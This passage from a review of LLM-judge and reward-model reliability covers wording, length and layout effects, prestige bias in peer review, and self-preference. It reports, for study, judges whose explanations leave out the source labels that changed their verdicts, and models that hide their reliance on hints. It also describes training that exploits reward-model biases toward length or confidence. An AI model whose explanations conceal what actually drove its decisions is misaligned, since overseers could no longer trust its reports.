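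Rating summaries produced the largest effect mainly because the scale has five points. A judge that is almost as likely to give a 3 as a 4 can easily change its rating, and most changed ratings seem to have moved by only one point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the excess fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. That was still the largest of the four, so the number of points on the scale doesn't explain the whole effect. The judges also did poorly on this task. The best of them matched the rounded average of three human ratings on 45% of summaries, and always answering 4 would have matched 35%.

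A judge that varies a lot between reruns can look less sensitive to wording than it is. A rewording that lowers the probability of a "yes" from 70% to 30% adds only 16 percentage points to the excess flip rate, because the rate depends on the square of the shift (0.4² = 0.16).

When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly to rate the summaries, it changed 0.2% of its ratings on a rerun and 20.8% after rewording. When they ran it inside agent software, which sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature, it changed 31.6% on a rerun and 44.0% after rewording. The difference between the rewording and rerun rates fell from 20.6 to 12.4 percentage points, even though the judge had become less reliable. The averages in the table therefore leave out any result where a judge gave the same judgement on fewer than 90% of reruns.

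Among the remaining results for summaries, the excess ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 for Llama 3 8B. Model size alone did not reliably predict the excess. Across three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the excess on factual statements was 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points respectively, and the 14-billion-parameter model was the most stable on relevance.

These results depend on both wordings asking the same question. An automated check confirmed that they request the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question, but nobody independently compared the 40 pairs of instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which one instruction reversed what the answers meant, so a judge whose assessment stayed the same appeared to change its verdict. Another limitation is that the current version has no judges from OpenAI.

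### Rewording or reformatting the item

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe software from the American research organisation RAND that edits items and checks whether a judge still returns the expected verdict. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks. On HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judges mainly give yes/no verdicts on whether a model's answer is harmful. On Persuade, they score school pupils' essays from 1 to 6. The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of transcripts of AI agents and involved other kinds of test.

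The layout tests added or removed blank lines, inserted extra spaces, or indented lines, without changing the words. Other tests paraphrased or expanded the text. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

| Version of the item | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| New layout (range over three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
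| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges' performance more than paraphrase does. Judges did worse after layout changes than after paraphrase on Persuade and HarmBench, but on FORTRESS they did much worse after paraphrase. On Persuade, judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of the identical copies, so the low figures for new layouts may have nothing to do with layout. HarmBench gives better evidence of a layout effect, because the three layout tests averaged 56%, about 13 points below the identical copies.

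Most of these tests used about ten items. A judge that gets six out of ten right could have a true rate from 26% to 88%, and averaging the four judges helps less than it seems to, because they all judged the same items. The results are a reason to test layout, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its effect.

Scores on a scale were again less stable than yes/no labels. Averaged over the tests, each judge matched 37% to 53% of the expected scores on Persuade, compared with 60% to 79% of the labels on HarmBench and FORTRESS. As with the summaries, part of this gap arises because an essay score that is one point off counts as a complete miss.

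In a much larger test, *Judging a Review by its Cover* compares 674 human peer reviews of machine-learning papers with 4,044 versions that language models had rewritten while keeping the judgements and arguments. GPT-5-mini scored both sets on 29 criteria, all meant to measure substance rather than style. People checked 50 of the pairs, and in 94% of their answers they judged that both versions would give an author essentially the same feedback.

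Rewriting the reviews shifted their scores significantly on 23 of the 29 criteria. Random variation between runs can't easily explain these shifts, because it would mostly cancel out in an average. The direction of the shift depended on the criterion. Rewriting raised scores for objectivity and comprehensiveness by almost 0.4 on scales from 0 to 5, but lowered scores for analytical depth by 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 10.

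Only seven criteria met the study's test of robustness, and most of these concerned specific content, such as the number of actionable suggestions in a review. Concrete criteria may well be more stable than broad ones. But the test allowed an average shift of up to a fifth of the standard deviation of the score changes, so noisier criteria could shift more and still pass. The number of insights in a review, for example, could shift by about one on average.

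Even a small shift in scores can change how a judge ranks close competitors. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested five programs that score how well a caption fits an image in *Do Image–Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* Harmless changes to the picture or the phrasing moved the scores by about 6–9% on average. For systems only 0.7% apart, such shifts reversed the ranking in up to about 37% of cases.

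### How length and formatting get into reward models

People who compare chatbot answers often choose the longer one. They did so in about 70% of comparisons in the MT-Bench votes that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. They may have liked the extra content or taken length as a sign of effort, but it's impossible to tell which from the votes alone.

A reward model learns from votes like these. The usual method assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference between their rewards:

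$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the votes. Suppose longer answers win 70% of the time and length is the model's only cue. The best fit then gives the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Better cues would shrink the bonus, but some of it would remain as long as length still helped to predict votes.

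Tidy formatting can also raise an answer's score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that reward models may favour. These features often occur together in chatbot answers, which makes it hard for a model to learn which of them people liked.

The developer then trains a language model to produce answers with high rewards. To stop it from drifting too far from the original model, the developer usually adds a penalty for changing the probabilities of answers, with a strength β. The best possible model under this arrangement gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

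$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Dividing by a small β magnifies any difference in reward. Suppose the original model gives a long answer half the time and a short one otherwise, and the only difference in reward is the bonus of 0.85. Training then multiplies the odds of a long answer by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$.

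| Penalty strength β | Share of long answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, a preference that people showed in 70% of comparisons becomes almost universal in the model's output. The people who voted may not have wanted this, because preferring the longer of two particular answers doesn't mean wanting every answer to be long. Training can also make answers longer than any that people compared, and at those lengths the reward is only an extrapolation.

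In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite research from 2024 that found that learned rewards were correlated with length and that models became wordier after training. To test what happens when a developer tries to prevent this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B to maximise the score of a current reward model, with and without a deduction for every token.

The deduction shortened the answers, as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and make more errors on open-ended factual questions, although its results on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training pressure had shifted from length to expressed confidence, a correlated feature. A simpler mechanism may also have contributed, since hedges and explanations make answers longer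 and the deduction discourages them directly.

### Reward models under rewording and changes of style

Testers can compare the effect of style with that of correctness by varying both. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier tests of this kind, paired right and wrong answers to the same question and presented each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. A reward model should score the right answer higher whatever the styles. When the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, a leading reward model scored the right one higher only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

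In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a reward of 4.48 to the correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward only to 4.47. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward to 4.66.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to an existing benchmark and tested ten reward models. The edits included paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in computer code. In most cases both answers being compared were edited in the same way, so their ranking should not have changed.

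Wu and colleagues found that, in the original benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct answer happened to have its result in a box and every wrong answer had it under the heading "Answer". When they swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so some of what had looked like mathematical ability was probably recognition of a format. The best classifier on the original benchmark also lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

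Paraphrase usually reduced accuracy less than the other edits did. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained by a standard method, accuracy on ordinary conversations fell by 5.0 points after paraphrase and by an average of 15.9 points after the other edits. On reasoning questions, it fell by 4.9 and 21.9 points. On safety questions, paraphrase reduced accuracy more, by 11.8 points compared with 9.1, which resembles the reversal on FORTRESS. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so the share of verdicts that changed was larger than the fall in accuracy.

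By 2026 the bias towards length had reversed in some reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that rewards only correctness should score the short and verbose correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

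None of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but often chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models, by contrast, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. They also found that reward models favour or penalise answers according to how closely their style resembles that of particular language models.

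### Why findings about length conflict

Norman and colleagues' audit of 21 judges found negligible verbosity bias. This seems to conflict with the results for reward models, but studies of length measure different things.

Edits to an answer's length differ in kind and size. A tester can make an answer longer by repeating it, adding polite filler or explaining more, and a judge may ignore repetition but reward explanation. Shortening an answer can remove much of its content. In Liu and colleagues' test, the concise chat answers averaged 40 tokens and the detailed correct ones averaged 351, so the concise versions were in effect summaries. A judge may respond strongly to a change of that size but hardly respond to an extra sentence.

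The labels used to test a judge matter as much as the edit. If people and a judge both choose the longer answer in 70% of comparisons, the judge will show no bias relative to people, even if both favour padding. The opposite happens when the test set includes only comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a set from real votes in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting. A judge that leans towards length will do badly on this set, but so will a judge that sensibly treats length as weak evidence of content, because the longer answer is never the preferred one.

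A fairer check includes pairs where style favours the better answer as well as pairs where it favours the worse one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses Liu and colleagues' benchmark, in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" pairs and the wrong answer has it in "hard" pairs. A model that judges only substance should do equally well on both, so a large difference in accuracy shows sensitivity to style.

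Newer judges may also differ from the ones that made length bias well known, because developers have been correcting for it since at least 2024. Given the reversal that Fein and colleagues found, the average bias across several models could also be close to zero even if each model is biased. Finally, the audit tested LLM judges rather than reward models, and LLM judges can apply a stated criterion.

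Correlations in ordinary use are weaker evidence than edits. *PIKA* (2025) reports on 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The answers a reward model chose were on average 7.5% longer than those it rejected, and it chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, compared with an expected 20% if length were unrelated to the choice. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31. So length wasn't the dominant factor, but we can't tell from these figures whether the model rewarded length itself or content that takes up space.

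### When length and layout are relevant

Length usually matters because a longer answer may supply a missing step or a warning, and because it takes longer to read. A judge should count both effects when deciding which answer would help the user more, but neither when deciding whether the final result is correct. Even then, length is irrelevant as evidence only once the judge knows what the answer contains, so a test has to hold the content fixed. Fein and colleagues could do this fairly well because a mathematical solution stays correct when someone pads it out. The longer versions used by Dev and colleagues added explanation, which might improve a school essay.

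Layout can help a reader in the same way. Numbered steps help someone assemble a shelf, but the symbols that produce headings and bold type are clutter in a program that displays them as plain characters. Sometimes layout is part of the content. In the programming language Python, indentation determines which lines a loop repeats, so indenting a line differently, which would be harmless in an essay, can change what a program does.

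Some edits keep the meaning but make the text less pleasant to read. Wu and colleagues accept that an answer wrapped in twenty quotation marks may deserve a lower score, so they mainly check whether the better of two answers still scores higher after both get the same edit. This makes their test fairer, but it can miss edits that shift both scores by a similar amount, and those shifts matter if the scores are used in training.

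It is harder to say whether wording that expresses uncertainty is irrelevant. Fein and colleagues began answers with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included the hedge. The hedge should make no difference if answers are judged only on correctness, but it matters if they are judged on usefulness, because it tells the reader how far to rely on the answer. A hedge should then count in favour of a wrong answer, yet all five reward models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones.

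The best amount of detail depends on whose standard the judge is supposed to apply. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 LLM judges (a different group from the audit's) compare about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 datasets, both overall and on qualities such as clarity and detail. The preferred answers tended to be more verbose in one dataset and less verbose in another. A judge that consistently favours long answers would therefore look accurate on the first and biased on the second.

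Cao and colleagues excluded two judges with severe position bias and found that, even when two of the remaining judges chose different winners, they agreed on 86% of the comparisons of individual qualities. In one case, 19 judges all found the same home-workout plan more specific, but they split 8 to 11 on which plan was better. When instructions don't say how much detail the reader wants, each judge has to decide how much detail should count.

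## The author's identity and other information about the source

A tester can change the author's name on a paper without changing anything else. This makes names easier to test than length or layout, since editing those may also alter the content. But a name can be informative, as the example of the two research groups showed, so a judge whose verdict changes with the name isn't necessarily making a mistake.

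### Reviewers with and without names

Reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) ran an experiment there to help decide whether to switch, which they report in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*. They divided the reviewers at random into two equal groups, and only one group could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to reviewers from both groups, normally two from each.

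Good papers by famous people would look like evidence of bias if the experiment didn't account for quality, so Tomkins and colleagues measured quality by the average score from the reviewers who couldn't see the names. Holding that score fixed, they estimated how much a feature such as a famous author raised the odds that a reviewer who could see the names would recommend acceptance. The last column of the table applies each estimate to a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of that recommendation.

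| Feature of the paper | Odds multiplied by | 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 47% |
| Famous author | 1.63 | 41% |
| Top-50 university | 1.58 | 40% |
| At least one female author | 0.78 (not significant) | 25% |

An author counted as famous if they had at least three earlier papers at WSDM and 100 publications overall. Having a famous author helped a paper about as much as raising its blind score by 0.6 standard deviations.

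Seeing authors' names also affected which papers people wanted to review. Reviewers at WSDM bid for papers before the organisers assign them. Those who could see names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who couldn't, and their bids favoured papers from top universities and companies. So the two groups may have differed in more than whether they saw names. For example, one reviewer may have bid for a paper because they knew the author's earlier work, and another because they liked the topic.

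The experiment can't show which group judged better, because the blind scores are only opinions, and noisy ones. The scores that two blind reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of just 0.38.

That noise can also produce an apparent bias in the estimates when none exists, as *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) shows. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 1, that its average is 0.5 for famous authors' papers and 0 for the rest, and that half of the variation in blind scores is noise. If a famous author's paper and another paper both have a blind score of 1, the best estimate of each paper's quality is halfway between its score and its group's average, or 0.75 for the famous author's paper and 0.5 for the other. A reviewer who judged quality perfectly and never looked at the names would therefore still seem to favour famous authors.

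Stelmakh and colleagues found that, under plausible conditions, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate could have a rate of 50% or more. They claim only that this test can't establish the WSDM findings, not that the findings are wrong.

### One paper under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided these problems by using a single paper and deciding at random which name, if any, each reviewer saw. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written the paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so the affiliation didn't vary. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

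The main comparison covers 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named nobody, and who could learn a name only from the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 43% of reviewers would have made a different decision about whether to reject the paper had they seen the other author's name.

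Other reviewers learned the name from the invitation, as they would in ordinary single-blind review. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew when they agreed that the author was Inoua were less harsh than those who found out later. When the invitation named the author, Inoua's disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant, although Smith's advantage remained. Huber and colleagues therefore measured a larger penalty for the novice among reviewers who found out later than single-blind review would impose.

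Nobody measured the paper's quality independently, so we can't tell whether the reviewers who saw Smith's name, who recommended publication more often, were also right more often. Reviewers who saw different names had different evidence, so two opposite recommendations could both have been reasonable. Smith and Inoua both wrote the paper, but a reviewer who saw only Inoua's name had no way of knowing that a laureate had worked on it.

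Some of the other answers are harder to defend. The reviewers rated six statements about the paper, including one that the figures and tables were appropriate, and all six ratings were higher with Smith's name than with no name. A reviewer who has looked at the figures learns little more about them from the author's citation count. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises a person's ratings of specific qualities.

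In an older study, which Tomkins and colleagues recount, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted twelve published papers to the same prestigious journals that had accepted them, using invented author names and institutions. Nine got a full review, and the journals rejected eight of those. But the study had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under their original names. Reviewers disagree so often that the journals might have rejected some of the papers on resubmission anyway.

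A Nobel Prize is an unusually strong signal of status, and weaker signals may have much less effect. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports little evidence that an author's country or institution affects reviewers' judgements. The review *The present and future of peer review* describes such biases as highly sensitive to context.

### Attributing a statement to someone else

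Each of Huber's reviewers could see only one version of the paper, but a tester can show a language model the same text under many authors' names.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, once without a source and once under each of nine attributions. The attributions were a person, a person from France, China or the United States, a language model, and each of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

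When no source was given, the models agreed with one another's statements, with average ratings above 90%. The table shows how two of the attributions changed agreement.

| Model | "A person from China", international politics | "A language model", all topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4% | −0.53% |
| Grok 2 | −14.2% | −0.34% |
| Mistral | −4.5% (not significant) | −0.85% |
| o3-mini | −2.6% | +0.60% |

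Telling the models that a machine wrote the text had a real but tiny effect. Naming a person from China as the author lowered agreement in all four models, but the effect depended heavily on the topic. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.2% over all topics but rose by 1.2% on the war in Gaza.

In two cases, the models' explanations suggest that the rating changed because the model judged whether such a person would make the statement, instead of whether it was right. DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence when "a person" had written it, and 0% when "a person from China" had. Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement supporting universal public healthcare, but 0% when the author was American, on the grounds that the statement didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale picked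 these cases as illustrations, and each rating came from a single run, so chance may have contributed.

### Language models as referees

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. They attributed each paper in turn to eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, then compared each highly ranked version with each lower-ranked one. On the accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher score to the version from the higher-ranked university in 25% of comparisons and to the other version in 7%, and the rest were ties. With Llama 3.1 70B, 97% were ties.

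Whole-number scores can hide small shifts, because a model that moves slightly closer to giving a 7 may still give a 6. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore also computed an expected score from the probabilities the model assigned to each number. With Ministral 8B, the share of ties on accepted papers fell from 94% to 5%, and the stronger university won 69% of comparisons while the weaker one won 27%. They call this a hidden bias. But this method can count a difference of 0.01 as a win, so the 69% shows that the model tended to favour the stronger university, but not by how much.

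The university had a modest effect on decisions. QwQ-32B changed 21.4% of rejections to acceptances when the author was listed at a stronger university, and 17.5% when the author was listed at a weaker one. The author's publication record seemed to matter more. In at least 20% of comparisons, every model scored a paper higher when its author had 100 publications in leading venues instead of none, and the reverse was rare. The author's gender had a small effect, which differed in direction between models. All nine models came out before the ICLR 2025 deadline, so newer judges may behave differently.

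Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, studied one model, GPT-4o-mini, in much more detail. The model acted as both editor and reviewer for ten papers, with 40 invented authors at four real universities, and produced 402,500 responses. Moving an author from Harvard or Stanford to a less prestigious university nearby lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the share of recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%, though the evidence for this increase is weak (p = 0.045). All ten papers had already appeared in a leading journal, so few were near the borderline, where a small shift can change a decision.

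Howell and colleagues argue that the model was using prestige as a mark of status and not as evidence, because the text was identical, so the university carried no information about it. But the model hadn't been told that the universities were assigned at random, and in ordinary submissions a university may well indicate something about a paper. The experiment shows that the university influenced the score, but it can't show that the influence was unreasonable.

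A second test comes closer to showing an error. Howell and colleagues asked a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write CVs for the same invented people. It gave permanent posts far more often to people at the prestigious universities, though such posts are actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. It also gave permanent posts to 31% of women and 55% of men, when the true figures are 41% and 54%. A judge that made the same associations would give names the wrong weight. But a different model wrote the CVs, and they concern careers, not the quality of papers.

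### Labels that explanations leave out

A reader can sometimes tell from a judge's explanation that it took the author's identity into account. Macharla Vasu and colleagues quote a review by Gemini that treats an address at the University of Lagos as a sign of possible "resource constraints", and another review that calls an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". DeepSeek's comments on Taiwan also mentioned the supposed author's nationality.

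*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) and *The Silent Judge* (2025) report the opposite. The two are so alike in wording and results that they probably count as one piece of evidence. In their tests, a judge compares two answers, the first labelled as a human's and the second as a language model's. The tester then swaps the labels but not the answers, so a preference for the first position can't explain a change in the verdict. Judges most preferred answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as a human's, a language model's and an unknown source's. *The Silent Judge* reports shifts of 4–7% for GPT-4o on ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations. The judges never mentioned the labels in their justifications.

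Most of those justifications may have been accurate. If swapping the labels changes 5% of verdicts, the label made no difference to the other 95%, and their justifications had no reason to mention it. But the justifications for the changed verdicts didn't mention it either. Someone who checked these judges only by reading their explanations would conclude that they ignored the source.

Models also leave other influences out of their explanations. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which models relied on hidden hints to answer questions but didn't mention the hints when explaining their answers.

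A judge may also receive someone else's assessment along with the item. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a study in which judges moved towards earlier scores they had been shown, even when told to disregard them. In another study, models looking for faults in computer code found fewer after receiving a false assurance from an automated check. Yet judges often ignored an incorrect reference answer, so the effect depends on the task and on the form the information takes.

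### When a model judges its own answers

Developers often use a model to compare answers from several models, sometimes including its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher. It is hard to measure because the judge's answers may in fact be better. A judge that picks its own answer in 78% of pairs is clearly biased if its answers are better in only half of them, but perhaps not if they are better in 78%.

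To separate the two possibilities, a tester needs to know which answer is better from a source that doesn't depend on the judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Let A be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let m be how often the judge picks its own answer in those pairs, and u how often it picks its own answer in the others. The judge then picks itself more often than it deserves by

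$$(1 - A)\,u \;-\; A\,(1 - m).$$

The first term is the share of pairs that the judge should lose but awards to itself, and the second is the share that it should win but doesn't award to itself. If A is 0.7, u is 0.5 and m is 0.9, the result is 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08. The judge should win 70% of the pairs but awards itself 78%.

An unfair judge can still get a result of zero. If u is 0.35 and m is 0.85, both terms equal 0.105 and cancel out, but the judge still picks its own answer in over a third of the pairs it should lose. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* therefore treats u as the measure of harmful bias.

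Even u can be misleading, because a model that got a problem wrong may not know how to solve it and may then accept any plausible mistake, whoever made it. A fairer test keeps the question and the correct answer fixed, and replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. If the judge picks its own mistake 50% of the time and the other model's 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference suggests self-preference.

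*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested models on tasks with answers that can be checked. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of this preference was justified by their better performance. Some of it was harmful, mainly on items the judge had itself answered badly. A judge might accept anyone's mistake on those items, so some of the harmful preference may be due to inability. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but were more inclined to favour the wrong answers they did give. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful preference.

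Many tasks have no answers that can be checked, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other language models as the standard. This method can't reveal a bias that those models share with the judge.

### Recognition without a name

An answer still shows its model's habits of phrasing and layout when the model's name is hidden. A language model writes by choosing words it gives a high probability, so it will usually give its own answers a high probability when it reads them again. It may rate such text higher because the text is familiar, without identifying who wrote it. *Beyond the Surface* finds that a judge's preference for its own answers is influenced by both the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training.

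Germani and Spitale's data can be used to compare the effect of a statement's text with the effect of the label naming its source. With no source given, Mistral agreed slightly more with its own statements than with other models'. But when told that it had written a statement, it agreed less on average, whether or not this was true. DeepSeek and Grok 2 also agreed less with statements they had supposedly written. For Mistral, the text and the label had opposite effects, so a tester who varied only the label would have concluded that Mistral judged its own work harshly.

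Scientific papers can reveal their authors too. Tomkins and colleagues cite a program that identified anonymous papers' authors with 40–50% accuracy, rising to 80% for those with at least 100 earlier publications. Human reviewers often guess wrong, though many can now find the paper online.

Removing names may not hide a paper's authorship from a language model that was trained on the paper. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of their ten papers, because early versions or news coverage had been in its training data. They had to change the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. Well-known authors are probably the easiest to recognise in all these ways, so removing names is least effective for the authors who benefit most from being named.

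### Whether a track record should count

Tomkins and colleagues leave open whether reviewers are wrong to use authors' names. Some people think identity should count because a track record is evidence, and Good's theorem supports them in the case of an ideal reasoner. Others think reviewers should judge only the work, because two papers of equal merit should get the same verdict whoever wrote them. They also point out that reputations come partly from earlier verdicts. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of eminent scientists to get too much credit and unknown ones too little.

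The two sides may mean different things by identity. A name can reveal someone's record, but it can also reveal their sex, nationality and fame, none of which measures reliability. An editor could tell a reviewer that other groups had confirmed 18 of a laboratory's last 20 findings without naming the laboratory. The information also has to be true. In an LLM judge's input, "written by an expert" is just text that the person who wants a good verdict may have typed.

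Even an accurate record matters more for some items than for others, because items differ in how much of the evidence they contain.

A mathematical proof contains nearly all the evidence for its own correctness, so the author's name adds nothing for a referee who has checked every step. Supporters of using track records can reply that nobody checks every step of a 200-page proof, and a good record does make the unchecked steps more likely to be sound. But this is mainly a reason to think the proof is worth checking. If referees also check a famous author's proof less carefully, they are most likely to miss errors in the papers that other people will trust most. And if they use fame to decide what to read, a correct proof by an unknown author may never get a referee.

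Suppose a laboratory reports that a drug shrank tumours in mice. A referee can check the statistics but can't see whether the staff measured the tumours as they say they did. The report is partly testimony, so it makes sense to ask whether the same people's earlier reports were reliable. The case for judging the work alone is weak here, because the work doesn't contain what the referee needs to know. The referee should look at how often other groups have confirmed the laboratory's findings. Prizes and a well-known university indicate this only indirectly. Having no publications isn't a bad record, and the referee should assume a new author is as reliable as newcomers usually are.

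Whether the author's identity is relevant still depends on the criterion being judged. Judging whether the conclusions follow from the reported data means taking the data as given, so the laboratory's honesty is irrelevant. Huber's reviewers were asked almost exactly this question, and they agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions when they saw Smith's name.

If a forecaster says only that a bill has a 70% chance of passing by March, a judge has no argument to assess and little to go on except the forecaster's record. One common measure of that record is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities stated in past forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

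Suppose a forecaster who has averaged 0.10 says 70%, and another who has averaged 0.25 on the same questions says 30%. A judge estimating the bill's chances should lean towards 70%. Ignoring the records would mean treating the two forecasts as equally good, which nobody has reason to believe. If the forecasters also give their reasons, a judge who understands the subject can rely less on the records. Once March has passed, the stated probability and the outcome are enough to score each forecast, so the forecaster's identity should make no difference.

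## Whether verdicts change when the evidence changes

A test of invariance can't expose a judge that labels everything an AI agent does "safe". To catch such a judge, a tester has to make an edit that changes the correct verdict, such as adding a line in which the agent empties a customer's bank account, then check whether the judge's verdict changes too.

The tester should change the evidence as little as possible. If a tester replaces a sound proof with an unsound one by a different author, a judge may reject the unsound one only because it is shorter or clumsier. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign in the sound proof leaves its length, layout and style almost the same, so a judge that relies on those features will miss the error.

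### Contrast sets and planted errors

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed tests of this kind because models were doing well on benchmarks by taking shortcuts. In one dataset, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where it does. A model that learns to answer "no" whenever "cat" appears will score better than it should.

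They propose that the people who built a dataset edit its test items by hand, usually so that the right answer changes. For example, one item pairs two photographs with the claim that one of them shows two dogs of similar colour face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or "dogs" to "cats", makes the claim false. A group of near-identical items like this is called a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets every version right. A model that is right 80% of the time on each of four versions, independently, passes only 41% of sets.

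Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues point out that these tests can reveal a failure but can't confirm success, because nobody can label every possible edit of an item.

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, applied the idea to LLM judges in a benchmark called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo answered several hundred questions and then planted errors in the answers, and students with a background in language models checked the results. Some errors were factual, such as writing London instead of Poland, and others were mistakes in arithmetic, spelling or following instructions. The benchmark has 1,884 answers with an error that should lower their score and 516 controls, such as paraphrases, whose score should stay the same.

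The five judges, all widely used at the time, missed the drop in quality in over half of the cases on average. They did better when they had a correct answer to compare with. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged. The scoring scale may explain part of the shortfall, since one misspelt word in a long answer hardly deserves the loss of a whole point, but it doesn't explain why judges missed wrong final answers in mathematical solutions.

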